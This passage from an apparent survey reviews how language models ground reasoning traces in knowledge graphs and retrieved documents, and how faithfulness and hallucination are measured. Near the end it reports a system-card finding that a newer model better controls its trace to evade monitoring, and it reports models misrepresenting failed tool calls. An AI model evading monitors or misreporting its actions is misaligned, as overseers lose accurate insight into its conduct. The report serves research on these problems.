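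The Birri trace fits these numbers. Its first triple, about the director, is false, and its second, about Birri's birth year, is true. With θ at 0.75, the trace fails, and the program adds the fact that Ortega directed the film. The model then rewrites everything and can drop the true but useless triple about Birri. With θ at 0.5, the trace passes because its fluent explanation makes up for the false triple, which the system's own check scored at zero. The system then returns 1925 along with that triple.

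Wang and colleagues tried thresholds from 0 to 1 and up to five rounds, and found that most of the improvement came in the first three rounds. They write that a small threshold sends almost every question back for another attempt, and they attribute a drop in accuracy below 0.25 to injecting too much knowledge. This is puzzling because a small threshold in their algorithm lets nearly every answer pass at once, so the program injects very little.

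The paper calls the similarity term faithfulness, although the term gives the same score whether the model took the year from its triples or from memory. A post-hoc rationalisation may even have an advantage, because it is written to connect a question with an answer, which is close to what the term rewards.

The term is probably a weak test of trace-answer consistency too. Changing the final answer from 1941 to 1925 alters one item in a long string, so the similarity may barely change. Wang and colleagues compared their similarity measure with two alternatives and found that it gave the highest answer accuracy on most tasks. That is a sensible reason to use it in a question-answering system, but Jacovi and Goldberg warn against judging faithfulness by accuracy.

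### What the triples contribute

With gpt-3.5-turbo, Chain-of-Knowledge prompting scored 0.6 to 2.8 percentage points higher than ordinary chain-of-thought prompting across six commonsense and factual tasks. The check and the extra attempts added another 0.7 to 1.5 points. The table gives accuracy in percent. In the voting column, the system samples ten ordinary traces and takes the most common answer.

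| Task | Chain of thought | Chain of thought with voting | Chain-of-Knowledge prompting | Chain-of-Knowledge prompting with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 76.5 | 78.2 | 77.1 | 77.8 |
| StrategyQA | 62.6 | 63.7 | 63.8 | 64.5 |
| OpenBookQA | 82.6 | 85.0 | 83.5 | 85.0 |
| ARC-Challenge | 84.9 | 86.5 | 85.7 | 86.6 |
| Sports understanding | 84.0 | 86.5 | 85.9 | 87.0 |
| BoolQ | 65.1 | 66.6 | 67.9 | 69.2 |
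| Last letters | 73.0 | 74.5 | 63.1 | 65.4 |

These gains are modest. Voting alone, with no triples, did better than Chain-of-Knowledge prompting on four of the six knowledge tasks, though it requires generating ten traces for each question. In the last-letters task, where the model joins the final letters of several words, writing triples lowered the score by almost ten points. The check recovered only a little of that loss, even though Wang and colleagues had built a special knowledge base with the last letter of each word.

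On GSM8K, a benchmark of school arithmetic problems, accuracy rose from 79.1% to 83.2%, a larger gain than on any of the knowledge tasks. The arithmetic steps were not checked, because there was no knowledge base for arithmetic. Part of the benefit therefore seems to come from breaking a problem into small structured pieces, whether or not those pieces are facts that can be looked up.

Wang and colleagues found further evidence of this when they replaced a growing share of the triples in the worked examples with random ones from the knowledge base. Accuracy fell only slightly as the share rose, even when every triple was wrong. Worked examples from a different field also lowered accuracy less than one might expect. With arithmetic examples, the accuracy of text-davinci-002, an older model, dropped from 75.4% to 73.6% on CommonsenseQA and from 66.6% to 61.4% on StrategyQA.

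So the demonstrations mainly teach a format. Their triples concern other questions, and the model apparently doesn't need them to be true, or even relevant, to learn to write its own. This doesn't show whether the model's own triples affect its answer. It might follow them closely, or it might write them and still answer from memory. Testing this would require changing a triple that the model wrote for the question at hand and letting it continue from there. The second attempt is similar because it gives the model corrected triples, but it also gives the model new information and another try, so the gain has several possible explanations.

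A more recent result suggests that writing the evidence before the answer doesn't always help. Canedo (2026), in *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering*, gave six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google a set of triples from Wikidata. The standard prompt asked for an answer followed by the triples the model had used, so the written evidence couldn't have produced the answer. Putting the evidence first lowered F1 by 0.021 on a scale from 0 to 1. Writing out the triples may have been redundant because these models, unlike those in Wang and colleagues' first round, already had the facts in their prompts.

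### Planning a path, then retrieving it

In Chain-of-Knowledge prompting, the knowledge base comes in only after the model has committed itself to an answer. Luo, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning on Graphs*, bring the graph in earlier. Their system first has a language model write a relation path, which is a sequence of relations with no names in it. For the running example, a good plan is "director → year of birth". A program then starts from the film's entry in the graph and follows those relations, returning every chain that fits:

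*El Tío Disparate* → director → Palito Ortega → year of birth → 1941.

Finally, the same language model reads the question and the retrieved chains, and writes an answer with an explanation.

The model never needs to know who directed the film, and the plan has no place for Birri's name. Luo and colleagues also point out that the relations in a graph change less often than its entities, so a plan keeps working after someone updates the facts. In symbols, with G for the graph and z for a relation path,

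P(a | q, G) = Σ_z P(a | q, z, G) × P(z | q).

The first factor is the reading stage and the second is the planning stage. In practice, the system uses only the three most probable plans.

A language model does not come with a list of the relations a given graph uses, so Luo and colleagues trained LLaMA2-Chat-7B on those in Freebase, a large public graph with about 20,000 relations. For each training question, a program found the shortest paths in the graph between an entity in the question and the known answer, and the model learned to write the relations along those paths.

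A shortest path through the graph can reach the correct answer through the wrong relation. For example, Ortega both directed and starred in *El Tío Disparate*. If the graph records both facts, "director → year of birth" and "actor → year of birth" are equally short and both lead to 1941, but only the first matches the question, which asks about the director. Training on that question would reward either plan.

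WebQSP and CWQ are benchmarks built on Freebase, and CWQ is the harder of the two. The system's top answer was correct for 85.7% of questions on WebQSP and 62.6% on CWQ. ChatGPT scored 66.8% and 39.9% without the graph, and 81.5% and 52.7% when given the retrieved chains.

Two ablations partly test whether the model used the chains. On WebQSP, removing the chains lowered the system's F1 from 70.8% to 49.7%, so the model could still answer many of the easier questions from memory, including what it had learned in fine-tuning. Replacing the chains with randomly chosen ones lowered F1 further, to 35.2%. The model evidently wasn't ignoring the chains, since irrelevant ones made it miss questions it could have answered without any. The CWQ results are less clear, because F1 was slightly higher with random chains (37.6%) than with none (33.8%).

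A plan usually retrieves more than one chain, so the model has to choose among them. If the system had returned the end of every chain, fewer than one in five of its answers on CWQ would have been right. In one of the paper's cases, the question is which stadium is home to the team that won the 1946 World Series. The graph leads from the series to the St. Louis Cardinals, and then through the same relations to two stadiums, Busch Stadium and Roger Dean Stadium. The model answered Busch Stadium, which matched the reference, and cited the chain ending there as the basis for its answer.

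That chain is real, but so is one that ends at the other stadium, and neither contains a reason to choose one stadium over the other. The explanation leaves out whatever led the model to prefer Busch Stadium, presumably something it had learned about the team. In the same case, the paper contrasts this answer with ChatGPT's, Sportsman's Park, which it treats as a hallucination. The Cardinals did play at Sportsman's Park in 1946, so the question is ambiguous, and the graph may have led the model to the expected answer without that answer being the better one.

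### Blocking paths that the graph does not contain

A system that plans first can still invent facts. *Graph-constrained Reasoning* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis by other researchers that found hallucination errors in 33% of cases when Reasoning on Graphs reasoned over its graph. The paper's newer system cannot invent facts in the reasoning path itself.

One method ties reasoning steps to stored facts while the model is generating text. For each question, a program collects every path of up to two steps that starts from an entity in the question. It writes each path as a string and stores the strings in a prefix tree, where strings with the same beginning share a branch. As the model writes its path, the program sets the probability of a possible next token to 0 if adding that token would no longer match the beginning of a stored path.

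After "*El Tío Disparate* → director →", the tree might have only one branch, which spells out Palito Ortega. Birri's name then has probability zero, however likely it would be without the constraint. Once the path is complete, the constraint ends and the model generates a candidate answer normally.

The small model that does this (a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B in the main experiments) produces ten paths, each with a candidate answer. A larger general model, either ChatGPT or GPT-4o-mini, then reads all ten and writes the final answer. The larger model's output is also unconstrained. Without the larger model, F1 dropped from 73.2 to 57.0 on WebQSP and from 60.9 to 39.4 on CWQ.

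With ChatGPT in the second stage, the system gave at least one correct answer on 92.6% of WebQSP questions and 72.7% of CWQ questions, more than any method Luo and colleagues compared it with. It took 3.6 seconds per WebQSP question, while a method in which a model explores the graph through repeated calls took about 16.

### What "zero hallucination" covers

The paper's main claim is reasoning with zero hallucination, and it reports a faithful reasoning ratio of 100% on both benchmarks. This ratio is the share of correctly answered questions for which the generated path exists in the graph. A score of 100% was almost guaranteed for the constrained system, because the program blocks any path that isn't in the graph.

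This guarantee is valuable for some purposes. An auditor who sees the path from the film to Ortega to 1941 can be sure that the graph contains both links, so the path is grounded in the sense used so far. The path is true only if those links are correct. If someone has entered Birri as the director, the tree contains only the wrong name, and the constraint will stop the model from writing the right one even if the model learned it in training. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that graphs contain errors and gaps, and that the resulting false positives are hard to detect without outside evidence.

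The guarantee also doesn't cover whether the links are relevant to the question. When asked which electorate the Australian politician Anna Bligh represented, the system followed her government position to its jurisdiction and answered Queensland. Every link was in the graph, but the correct answer was the electoral district of South Brisbane.

A correct answer can rest on a path that doesn't establish it. For the question of who the historian Niall Ferguson's wife is, the paper praises the path from Ferguson to his son Thomas and from Thomas to his parent Ayaan Hirsi Ali. Hirsi Ali is the right answer, but the path shows only that she and Ferguson have a child together, not that they are married. The same relations would also lead from Thomas back to Ferguson himself. Inferring the marriage requires other knowledge, perhaps just the general expectation that parents are married.

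A system can also fail because the graph lacks a needed fact. Freebase had no entry for the actor who plays Ken Barlow in the British soap opera *Coronation Street*, so no valid path could reach William Roache, and the system answered "Ken Barlow". *GRACE* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model could recognise such gaps. For each of 4,028 questions, the researchers deleted a necessary link from the graph, left the related facts in place, and included "insufficient information" among the four answer options. A Qwen3.5 model with 35 billion parameters, given the whole remaining graph, chose that option only 55% of the time. Highlighting the most relevant facts made it less accurate in these cases, since facts can all be relevant without being sufficient to answer the question. Adding a separately trained component to judge whether the graph was sufficient raised the figure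 to 68%, but also led to some refusals where the graph did support an answer.

None of this addresses process faithfulness. The most informative evidence on that comes from a test in which Luo and colleagues switched the constraint off. Accuracy fell noticeably on WebQSP but hardly changed on CWQ, even though only 48.1% of the correct CWQ answers now came with a path that existed in the graph. The other paths weren't necessarily all false, since a path can be true and still missing from Freebase. But on CWQ, the harder benchmark, the system seems to have been about equally good at finding answers whether or not its paths existed in the graph.

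The paper includes a possible example of this, a question about where the American football player JaMarcus Russell is from. Without the constraint, the model wrote a path giving his birthplace as Tampa but correctly answered "Mobile, Alabama", so it can't have got the answer from the path. With the constraint, the path ended in Mobile, and the model gave that as its answer. Luo and colleagues present the second output as faithful reasoning, which it may be if the model took its answer from the path this time. But the model may have reached the answer exactly as before, with the constraint only replacing a visibly wrong justification with a correct one. That would make the trace less useful to an auditor, because the mismatch that revealed the problem would be gone.

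The limit on path length raises a similar doubt. The system's tree held paths of at most two hops, yet it achieved an F1 of 43.8 on CWQ questions that need three or more. Some of the correct answers may have been within two hops of another entity in the question. For the rest, the models must have filled in something that no path contained.

Canedo estimated how much models rely on memory when they read triples and write their own answers. On 125 questions, average F1 was 0.627 when the prompt included the correct part of the graph and allowed the models to use their own knowledge too. It was 0.231 with triples from an unrelated question and 0.299 with no triples. The graph therefore accounted for a large part of the score, but the models still answered a fair number of questions correctly when the triples were irrelevant. Instructing them to use only the provided facts reduced the score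 with unrelated triples to 0.005.

The models mainly needed the triples on the path to the answer. When Canedo kept these and replaced the surrounding triples with unrelated material, F1 changed by only 0.003. This supports the idea behind both of Luo's systems, that finding the right path matters most. But these scores are averages over many questions, so they can't show whether a model used the path or its memory to answer a particular question.

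### Letting the graph compute the answer

The link between path and answer can be stronger if a program, rather than a language model, derives the answer from the path. *Compositional Chain-of-Relations for Faithful Knowledge Graph Question Answering with Large Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and Wang, 2026) describes such a system, which needs no training. A language model builds a chain of relations one at a time. At each step, a program lists the relations in the graph that could extend the chain, and the model ranks them and decides whether to continue, go back or stop. The program then converts the finished chain into a query, runs it and returns the result as the answer.

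Questions often include conditions as well as a path. Liu and colleagues use the example "Which American directors have worked with actors who won the Best Actor Oscar?" Earlier systems could follow the graph from the award to the actors and on to the directors, but then left the language model to judge from memory who was American. Such a system might keep Tom Hooper, who is British. The new method builds a second chain for the condition, in this case from the directors to their nationality, and keeps only the candidates that satisfy both:

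final answers = candidates ∩ entities that meet the condition.

In the running example, the main chain would go from the film to its director to a birth year, and a condition could require the director to be Argentine.

When both chains run successfully, they produce the answer, just as the programs that Logic-LM passes to its solver do. Anyone can rerun the query and get the same result. If someone deleted the triple that names Ortega as director, the query would no longer return 1941, whatever the model has memorized. But this guarantee applies only after the model has chosen the relations. The model ranks relations partly by how close they lead to where the answer is likely to be, so a model that already has an answer could choose relations that reach it.

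The graph often can't supply a complete chain. If the condition fails, the language model filters the candidates from memory. If the main chain fails, the model answers without the graph. The system logs which of these happened, and Liu and colleagues use the log to compute a score called the Knowledge-Grounded Rate. An answer computed entirely by query scores 1, one that combines query results with the model's own judgement scores 0.5, and one from memory alone scores 0. Read strictly, this definition would give Graph-constrained Reasoning at most 0.5, because a language model always decides its final answer.

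With GPT-4.1-mini, the new method scored 90.4% on WebQSP and 69.1% on CWQ. The best earlier method in the comparison scored 63.3% and 37.1%. Ordinary chain-of-thought prompting scored zero by definition but reached an F1 of 46.4 on WebQSP, which is another sign that a model can answer many of these questions from memory.

The rate is hard to interpret because answers can get half marks. A score of 69.1% could mean that queries computed 69.1% of the answers and the rest came from memory, or that queries computed only 38.2% and the model's judgement completed all the others. The log behind the score is more useful because it records each case separately. If the graph had no director for *El Tío Disparate*, Graph-constrained Reasoning would still have to print some valid path from the film, perhaps to its country of origin, beside whatever year the second model wrote. Liu and colleagues' system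 would also fall back on memory and could be just as wrong, but its log would show that the graph contributed nothing to the answer.

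## How much does grounding reduce factual errors?

Grounding usually reduces factual errors, but the size of the effect depends on whether one counts errors in the trace or in the answer. A model can wrongly name Birri as the director of *El Tío Disparate* and still give the correct answer, 1941, or it can write only true sentences and then give the wrong answer, 1925. Khot and colleagues noted both possibilities when they checked GPT-3's traces by hand, so the number of false traces is not a reliable measure of the number of wrong answers.

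### False statements in the trace

Khot and colleagues drew 40 random questions from each of four benchmarks and had GPT-3 write a trace for each question with no documents, with the paragraphs from a single search, and with the paragraphs from IRCoT's repeated searches. They marked a trace as wrong if it contained an untrue fact before the final answer sentence. GPT-3 made the most errors without documents and the fewest with IRCoT. Compared with a single search, repeated searching cut the number of traces with an error by 50% on HotpotQA and 40% on 2WikiMultihopQA.

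Those percentages compare two kinds of grounding, so the reduction compared with using no documents was larger. But each benchmark had 40 questions, so halving the errors could mean going from ten bad traces to five, and the researchers marked the traces themselves.

Khot and colleagues also found that traces written without documents often went wrong in the first sentence, while traces based on a single search tended to go wrong later. This makes sense because searching with the question mostly finds evidence for the first hop. An example of a first-sentence error comes from a MuSiQue question about a castle in the city where the performer of *A Collection 1984–1989* was born. Without documents, GPT-3 attributed the album to the band The The, gave London as the band's birthplace and answered "the Tower of London". The performer is Jane Siberry, who was born in Toronto, and the castle is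 Casa Loma.

Li and colleagues used ProgramFC, an automatic fact-checker, to check individual reasoning steps against Wikipedia. On HotpotQA, their framework raised the factual accuracy of the first step from 54.3% to 66.3% and of the second from 52.1% to 69.5%. The second step was slightly less accurate than the first before correction but more accurate after it, which fits their view that a corrected first step gives the model a better starting point for the second.

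About a third of the steps still failed the check. The framework also retrieves some of its evidence from Wikipedia, so the score partly measures whether the trace agrees with a source the system has already consulted.

Their human study, described earlier, supports the same conclusion. Across all 100 outputs, the volunteers judged the framework's trace more factual in 56% of cases and the uncorrected trace in 14%, with ties in the rest. The margin was 68% to 4% where the framework had answered correctly, but only 44% to 24% where it had answered wrongly. The second margin is weak evidence because it amounts to 22 outputs against 12 and the volunteers agreed only moderately.

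Yao and colleagues examined both traces and answers in 200 HotpotQA transcripts, which they labelled by hand. They took 50 transcripts with right answers and 50 with wrong answers from each of two methods, ReAct and ordinary chain-of-thought prompting. Among the transcripts with right answers, 6% of ReAct's contained invented facts or reasoning, compared with 14% for chain of thought. Among those with wrong answers, invention was the main failure in 56% of the chain-of-thought transcripts and in none of ReAct's.

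Right and wrong answers weren't equally common in the full test, so these shares need weighting. ReAct had an exact match score of 27.4%, and chain of thought had 29.4%. Multiplying through gives a rough breakdown of all answers:

| Outcome on HotpotQA | ReAct | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer, sound trace | 26% | 25% |
| Right answer, invented facts or reasoning | 2% | 4% |
| Wrong answer, invented facts or reasoning | 0% | 40% |
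| Wrong answer, faulty reasoning | 34% | 11% |
| Wrong answer, search found nothing useful | 17% | – |
| Right in substance, but worded differently from the reference | 21% | 20% |

On this estimate, grounding reduced the share of transcripts with invented material from about 44% to 2%. Yet the two methods gave almost the same number of right answers, even counting differently worded answers as right. With ReAct, faulty reasoning and failed searches mostly replaced invented facts as sources of error.

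The table shows zero cases in a sample of 50, but the true rate could still be several percent. Each transcript seems to have received only one label, so some of those labeled as faulty reasoning may also contain false statements.

### Wrong answers

ReAct was more accurate than chain of thought on FEVER, a fact-verification benchmark (60.9% vs. 56.3%). Yao and colleagues suggest that true and false claims there may differ by only a small detail, so a model gains more from looking up the facts.

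A later comparison, in *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), separates the effect of search from some other factors. It tested Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on seven question-answering benchmarks. Every search returned three passages from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. The table gives exact match in percent, averaged here separately over the three general benchmarks and the four multi-hop ones. Zhou and colleagues reprinted these results as baselines for their training method.

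| Set-up | All seven | General | Multi-hop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer, no documents | 18.1 | 22.7 | 14.6 |
| Reasoning trace, no documents | 10.6 | 9.6 | 11.4 |
| One search before answering | 30.4 | 44.2 | 20.0 |
| Reinforcement learning, no search | 27.6 | 34.6 | 22.4 |
| Reinforcement learning with search (Search-R1) | 43.1 | 52.5 | 36.1 |

The first and last rows use different starting models. Jin and colleagues used the instruction-tuned version of Qwen for the three untrained set-ups, because the base version didn't follow instructions. The 43.1% comes from the base version after training. The instruction-tuned version reached 38.5% after the same training.

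Training also accounts for part of the gain. The models in both reinforcement-learning rows were trained on questions from Natural Questions and HotpotQA, and training without search already raised the score well above that of a direct answer. The fairest estimate of what search adds is therefore the difference between the last two rows, which is 15.5 points for the base version and 11.4 points for the instruction-tuned version.

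A single search nearly doubled the score on the general benchmarks but helped much less on multi-hop questions. On 2WikiMultihopQA, it lowered exact match from 25.0% to 23.5%. The model trained without search did better on the multi-hop set than the untrained model with one search. This agrees with Khot and colleagues' finding about where errors occur.

### How a trace without evidence can lower accuracy

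Asking Qwen to reason without documents reduced its average score from 18.1% to 10.6% (second row of the table), even though a reasoning trace is supposed to help.

A reasoning trace can lower accuracy by making the answer depend on facts the model may recall incorrectly. Suppose a model recalls the director of *El Tío Disparate* correctly with probability 0.7 and, given the right director, recalls the director's birth year correctly with probability 0.8. If it relies only on the trace, it gets both steps right with probability 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. If it also has a direct association between the film and the year that is right with probability 0.6, it would do slightly better by answering immediately.

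Li and colleagues give a similar explanation for a similar result with ChatGPT, attributing it to hallucinations in the traces. With three worked examples in the prompt, asking for a trace lowered accuracy from 61.6% to 59.6% on MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions, and from 44.3% to 41.9% on physics questions. After their framework corrected the traces, accuracy was 70.5% on MedMCQA and 45.5% on the physics questions. However, the initial loss on MedMCQA did not hold with six worked examples, when asking for a trace raised accuracy from 64.4% to 66.4%.

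Asking the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen for a trace reduced its exact match score from 13.4% to 1.5%, and to zero on one benchmark. That drop is probably too large for false facts alone to explain. Exact match gives no credit for a correct year inside a longer sentence, so some of the loss may come from the format of the model's answers.

Writing a trace sometimes improves scores even without documents. On Bamboogle, one of the multi-hop benchmarks, the 7-billion-parameter model's score rose from 12.0% to 23.2% when it wrote a trace. A model of the same size that wrote traces after reinforcement learning without search also scored higher on average than the untrained model answering directly.

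Where false facts in the trace caused the loss, the model must have used the trace, because a model that completely ignored its trace would have answered just as well with it as without it.

### Recent models with and without search

Developers have since trained models to reason before they answer and to decide when to search. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares such models with and without web access. GPT-5 is no longer OpenAI's newest model, but the comparison is useful because the same models answered the same prompts in both conditions.

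The test used prompts from two public benchmarks. LongFact asks for detailed responses about concepts or about specific objects such as people and places, and FActScore asks for biographies. OpenAI's earlier reasoning model o3 listed the factual claims in each response. A separate instance of o3 used a browsing tool to check the claims in groups of ten and marked each as true, false or unsure. The table combines the error rates from two OpenAI charts, *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* and *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*.

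| Prompts | GPT-5 thinking, offline | GPT-5 thinking, browsing | o3, offline | o3, browsing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact, concepts | 1.1% | 0.7% | 5.9% | 4.5% |
| LongFact, objects | 1.4% | 0.8% | 7.9% | 5.1% |
| FActScore, biographies | 3.7% | 1.0% | 24.2% | 5.7% |

Browsing reduced errors by about three quarters on biographies for both models, but by less than half on the other prompts. Biographies contain many dates and places that may appear only rarely in a model's training data, so a search has more errors to correct.

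The choice of model mattered even more than browsing, as GPT-5 made fewer errors offline than o3 did with browsing on all three sets of prompts. Grounding therefore does not account for all of the improvement in recent systems, since models have also become more accurate, or more cautious, when they rely on memory.

These rates describe claims in the final responses, not in the traces, and they depend on an automatic grader. For a related test on real ChatGPT conversations, OpenAI found that its grader's factuality judgements agreed with people's 75% of the time. After examining the disagreements, it concluded that the grader tended to find more of the real errors than people did. That is reassuring, but 25% disagreement is high when the error rates themselves are around 1%.

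iThinkDifferent's *ChatGPT-5 shows fewer hallucinations but still makes mistakes* reports that, with browsing enabled, GPT-5 thinking made errors in 4.5% of its claims on the ChatGPT conversations and o3 made errors in 12.7%. Both models had lower error rates on the public prompts.

Short factual questions produce much higher error rates. On SimpleQA, a benchmark where each question has one brief answer, GPT-5 thinking without web access was right 55% of the time and wrong 40% of the time. A model writing a long response can leave out details it doesn't know. When a short question asks for one particular detail, the model can avoid an error only by knowing the answer or declining to give one.

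How often a model declines to answer has a large effect on its error rate. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares two smaller models on SimpleQA. The older o4-mini answered 24% of questions correctly and 75% incorrectly, and declined 1%. GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly but only 26% incorrectly, because it declined the other 52%. On accuracy alone, o4-mini looks slightly better, although it gave almost three times as many wrong answers. The exact-match scores for Qwen can't show this difference because they count both refusals and false answers as failures.

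Evidence from outside the developers is more mixed. GPT-5 got 39% of citations wrong in literature reviews when it had no internet access, according to a *Nature* report reposted by HumanProgress as *OpenAI's GPT-5 hallucinates less than previous models do*. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026), researchers asked five newer models for code and counted references to software packages that don't exist. The share of invented packages among those mentioned ranged from 3.63% (Claude Haiku 4.5) to 5.02% (GPT-5.4-mini). The best model in a 2024 study had a rate of 3.59%. This test is narrow and doesn't measure question answering, but it suggests that some kinds of invention have persisted in newer models.

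Refusals affect that study too. GPT-5.4-mini invented a larger share of the packages it mentioned than any other model, but it had the lowest rate of invention per response, 2.15%, because it refused almost a third of the prompts.

Other figures for recent models don't isolate the effect of search. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's own results, reports that Claude Mythos Preview answered 70.2% of questions correctly on SimpleQA Verified, a revised version of SimpleQA. If the model had access to documents, this single score can't show how much they helped.

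Scores from successive system cards are also risky to compare. Aigazine's *GPT-5.2 slashes hallucinations by 40%, new data shows* reports that OpenAI's later evaluation found errors in 0.8% of GPT-5.2's claims and 1.1% of GPT-5's. GPT-5's error rate had been 4.5% on the earlier ChatGPT conversations. The prompts or the grading must have changed, so the drop from 4.5% to 0.8% doesn't measure progress between the two models.

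### Errors that remain after grounding

Some errors remain because the search does not return the information needed to answer the question. The retrieved text may be about the wrong person, or it may cover only the first hop. The model then has to search again, decline to answer or fill the gap from memory. For a question about where the roller coaster Lost Gravity was made, Khot and colleagues found that the page on the ride didn't include the country.

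OpenAI disabled tools such as web browsing, or made them return error codes, and counted the responses that misrepresented what the model had done or found. The rate was 61% for o3 and 11% for GPT-5 thinking. OpenAI had specifically trained GPT-5 thinking to admit when it couldn't complete a task, so the improvement may not carry over to less obvious failures, such as a search that returns fluent text about the wrong film instead of an error code.

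Recognising that a question has no good answer is harder. On AbstentionBench, which includes underspecified and unanswerable questions, GPT-5 thinking declined to answer in 53% of the cases where it should have, compared with 44% for o3. Pham and colleagues reported a similar result when they deleted a necessary link from a knowledge graph.

A source can also be wrong or out of date, like the page that credits Birri in the earlier example. Li and colleagues acknowledge that outside sources can be noisy or conflict, and deal with this mainly by choosing authoritative ones.

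Standard tests may miss such errors. A grader that browses the web can land on the same mistaken page that the model used and mark the claim as true. Tests can also penalize correct answers. Yao and colleagues found HotpotQA questions with outdated reference answers, so a system that retrieves the current fact may lose a point. Jin and colleagues used a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, so an answer can match both the document and the benchmark but now be false.

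Gaps in the knowledge base cause further errors. Li and colleagues measured this on MedMCQA by adding sources in stages. ChatGPT's accuracy was 59.6% with an ungrounded trace and 67.1% with a set of medical flashcards. Adding UpToDate, a clinical reference work, raised it to 69.2%, and adding two biology sources raised it to 70.5%. Most of the gain came from the first source, which suggests that more documents of the same kind would not have fixed most of the remaining errors.

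Many of the errors that remain after grounding probably come from faulty inference. A model can have the right facts and combine them badly, or stop before using them all. Faulty reasoning was the most common problem in ReAct's wrong answers, and Yao and colleagues think that the fixed alternation of thoughts, actions and observations made the model's reasoning less flexible. If so, the grounding method itself caused some of the errors.

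Retrieved facts can make a sound trace worse. With three worked examples, Verify-and-Edit scored 39.9% on physics questions, below the 41.9% for unedited traces. With six, it scored 78.9% on biology questions, compared with 81.7% for unedited traces. Li and colleagues attribute such failures to editing the steps separately. Alternatively, physics questions may depend more on applying a principle than on looking up a fact, so retrieval would help less.

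### Why fewer errors don't establish faithfulness

Even when grounding improves both traces and answers, the better traces may not have caused the better answers. In most systems the model reads the documents both when it writes the trace and when it writes the answer, so better documents could improve both even if the trace had no effect on the answer. Zhou and colleagues compared two versions of Search-R1 that were about equally accurate, although one of them hardly ever stated its answer in the last thinking block.

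More capable models don't necessarily write more informative traces either. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes Astra as the company's most capable broadly deployed model, but reports that it is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitorability is how well an overseer can detect misbehaviour, largely by reading the trace. OpenAI found that Astra was better able to control what it writes in its trace and less likely to include incriminating information. These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring, so they may be weak evidence about ordinary factual questions.

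Unfaithfulness can also lower the error rate. If a model wrongly writes that Birri directed the film but then answers 1941 from a memorised association, its answer is correct because it did not rely on the false statement. This may explain some of the right answers that came with invented facts or reasoning in Yao and colleagues' sample, although others may have been lucky guesses, or the invented detail may not have affected the answer.

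## How is each step checked against the evidence?

An error rate describes a system's average performance. Auditing a single answer requires comparing each step of its trace with the evidence, then checking that the answer follows from the steps. People can do this by hand for a few traces, but checking many requires a program. The main kinds of program differ in their inputs and outputs.

| Check | Input | Output |
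|---|---|---|
| Graph path matching | question, trace, knowledge graph, sometimes the reference answer | whether the steps form a connected path in the graph |
| Entailment model | one claim and one passage | supported, contradicted or neither |
| Citation precision and recall | statements and the passages they cite | share of citations that help; share of statements with support |
| Model judge | question, documents, trace | a label for each step, often with an explanation |
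| Formal verification | trace and documents, translated into logic | whether each step follows from the documents and earlier steps |

Entailment models and citation scores mainly measure groundedness. The other three methods can also test trace-answer consistency if they treat the final answer as one more step.

### One trace, several scores

Most of these checks split a trace into claims and mark each as supported by the documents, contradicted by them or absent from them. Suppose a model has three pages. The first credits Palito Ortega as both director and star of *El Tío Disparate*, the second describes Ortega as an Argentine singer and actor born in 1941, and the third describes Fernando Birri as an Argentine film-maker born in 1925. Here are two invented traces that the model might write:

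| Step | Trace ending in 1925 | Mark | Trace ending in 1941 | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ortega starred in the film | supported | Ortega directed the film | supported |
| 2 | Birri directed it | contradicted | It was a box-office success | absent |
| 3 | Birri was an Argentine film-maker | supported | Ortega was an Argentine singer and actor | supported |
| 4 | Birri was born in 1925 | supported | Ortega was born in 1941 | supported |

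The step score is the share of steps that the documents support. Both traces score 3/4 = 0.75. The whole-trace score is stricter: it is 1 if the documents support every step and 0 otherwise, so both traces score 0. A developer who accepts any step score above 0.7 would accept both traces, even though they fail the whole-trace measure.

Neither score distinguishes the two traces, although the single bad step makes the first answer wrong and doesn't affect the second. Trace-answer consistency doesn't help either, because both answers, 1925 and 1941, follow from their traces. A checker would need to identify which steps the answer depends on.

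The step score also depends on how finely the program splits the text. Counting "Ortega was an Argentine singer and actor" as three claims (that he was Argentine, a singer and an actor) raises the second trace's score to 5/6, or 0.83. Padding the Birri trace with ten more accurate sentences copied from the three pages would similarly raise its score to 13/14, or 0.93. This matters more when developers train models on such scores, as in the VERITAS and CRAFT methods.

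Padding a trace with extra steps doesn't raise its whole-trace score, but the score penalizes long traces. If each step independently has a 95% chance of being supported, a ten-step trace has only about a 60% chance of being fully supported.

Even assigning the marks takes some judgement. The film page contradicts the claim about Birri only if the film had a single director. If it could have had two, the claim is absent from the page.

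### Entailment models and citation scores

An entailment model is a classifier that takes a passage and a claim and predicts whether the passage supports the claim, contradicts it or does neither. It takes little compute to run and can handle some differences in wording. But each claim must make sense on its own, so a program must first replace the "he" in "he was born in 1925" with a name.

Multi-hop claims are harder to check because their evidence is spread across pages. "The director of *El Tío Disparate* was born in 1941" follows only from the film's page and the page on its director, Ortega, together. An entailment model that reads one page at a time would find no support for it.

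Citation scores apply the same test to the sources a model cites. Citation recall is the share of statements whose cited passages, taken together, support them. Citation precision is the share of citations that contribute to that support. If the model cites all three pages for the sentence about the director's birth year, recall is 1 because the two pages needed to support it are included, and precision is 2/3 because the page on Birri adds nothing. A model can score 1 on both measures by writing a sentence from memory and then finding pages that support it.

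The timing of evidence retrieval also matters. Pham and colleagues point out that REVEAL, an earlier benchmark of labelled reasoning steps, searched for evidence only after the model had written its trace. An "unsupported" label in REVEAL may therefore mean that the search missed an existing page that supports the step.

### Turning a trace into a graph path

*Direct Evaluation of Chain-of-Thought in Multi-hop Reasoning with Knowledge Graphs* (Nguyen, Luo and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to score traces directly instead of inferring their quality from the answers. It tested six models on multi-hop questions from CWQ and GrailQA, two benchmarks built on Freebase.

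Worked examples in the prompt taught the models to write their reasoning in a regular format. For each step, a program then looked for the closest triple in Freebase, using this score:

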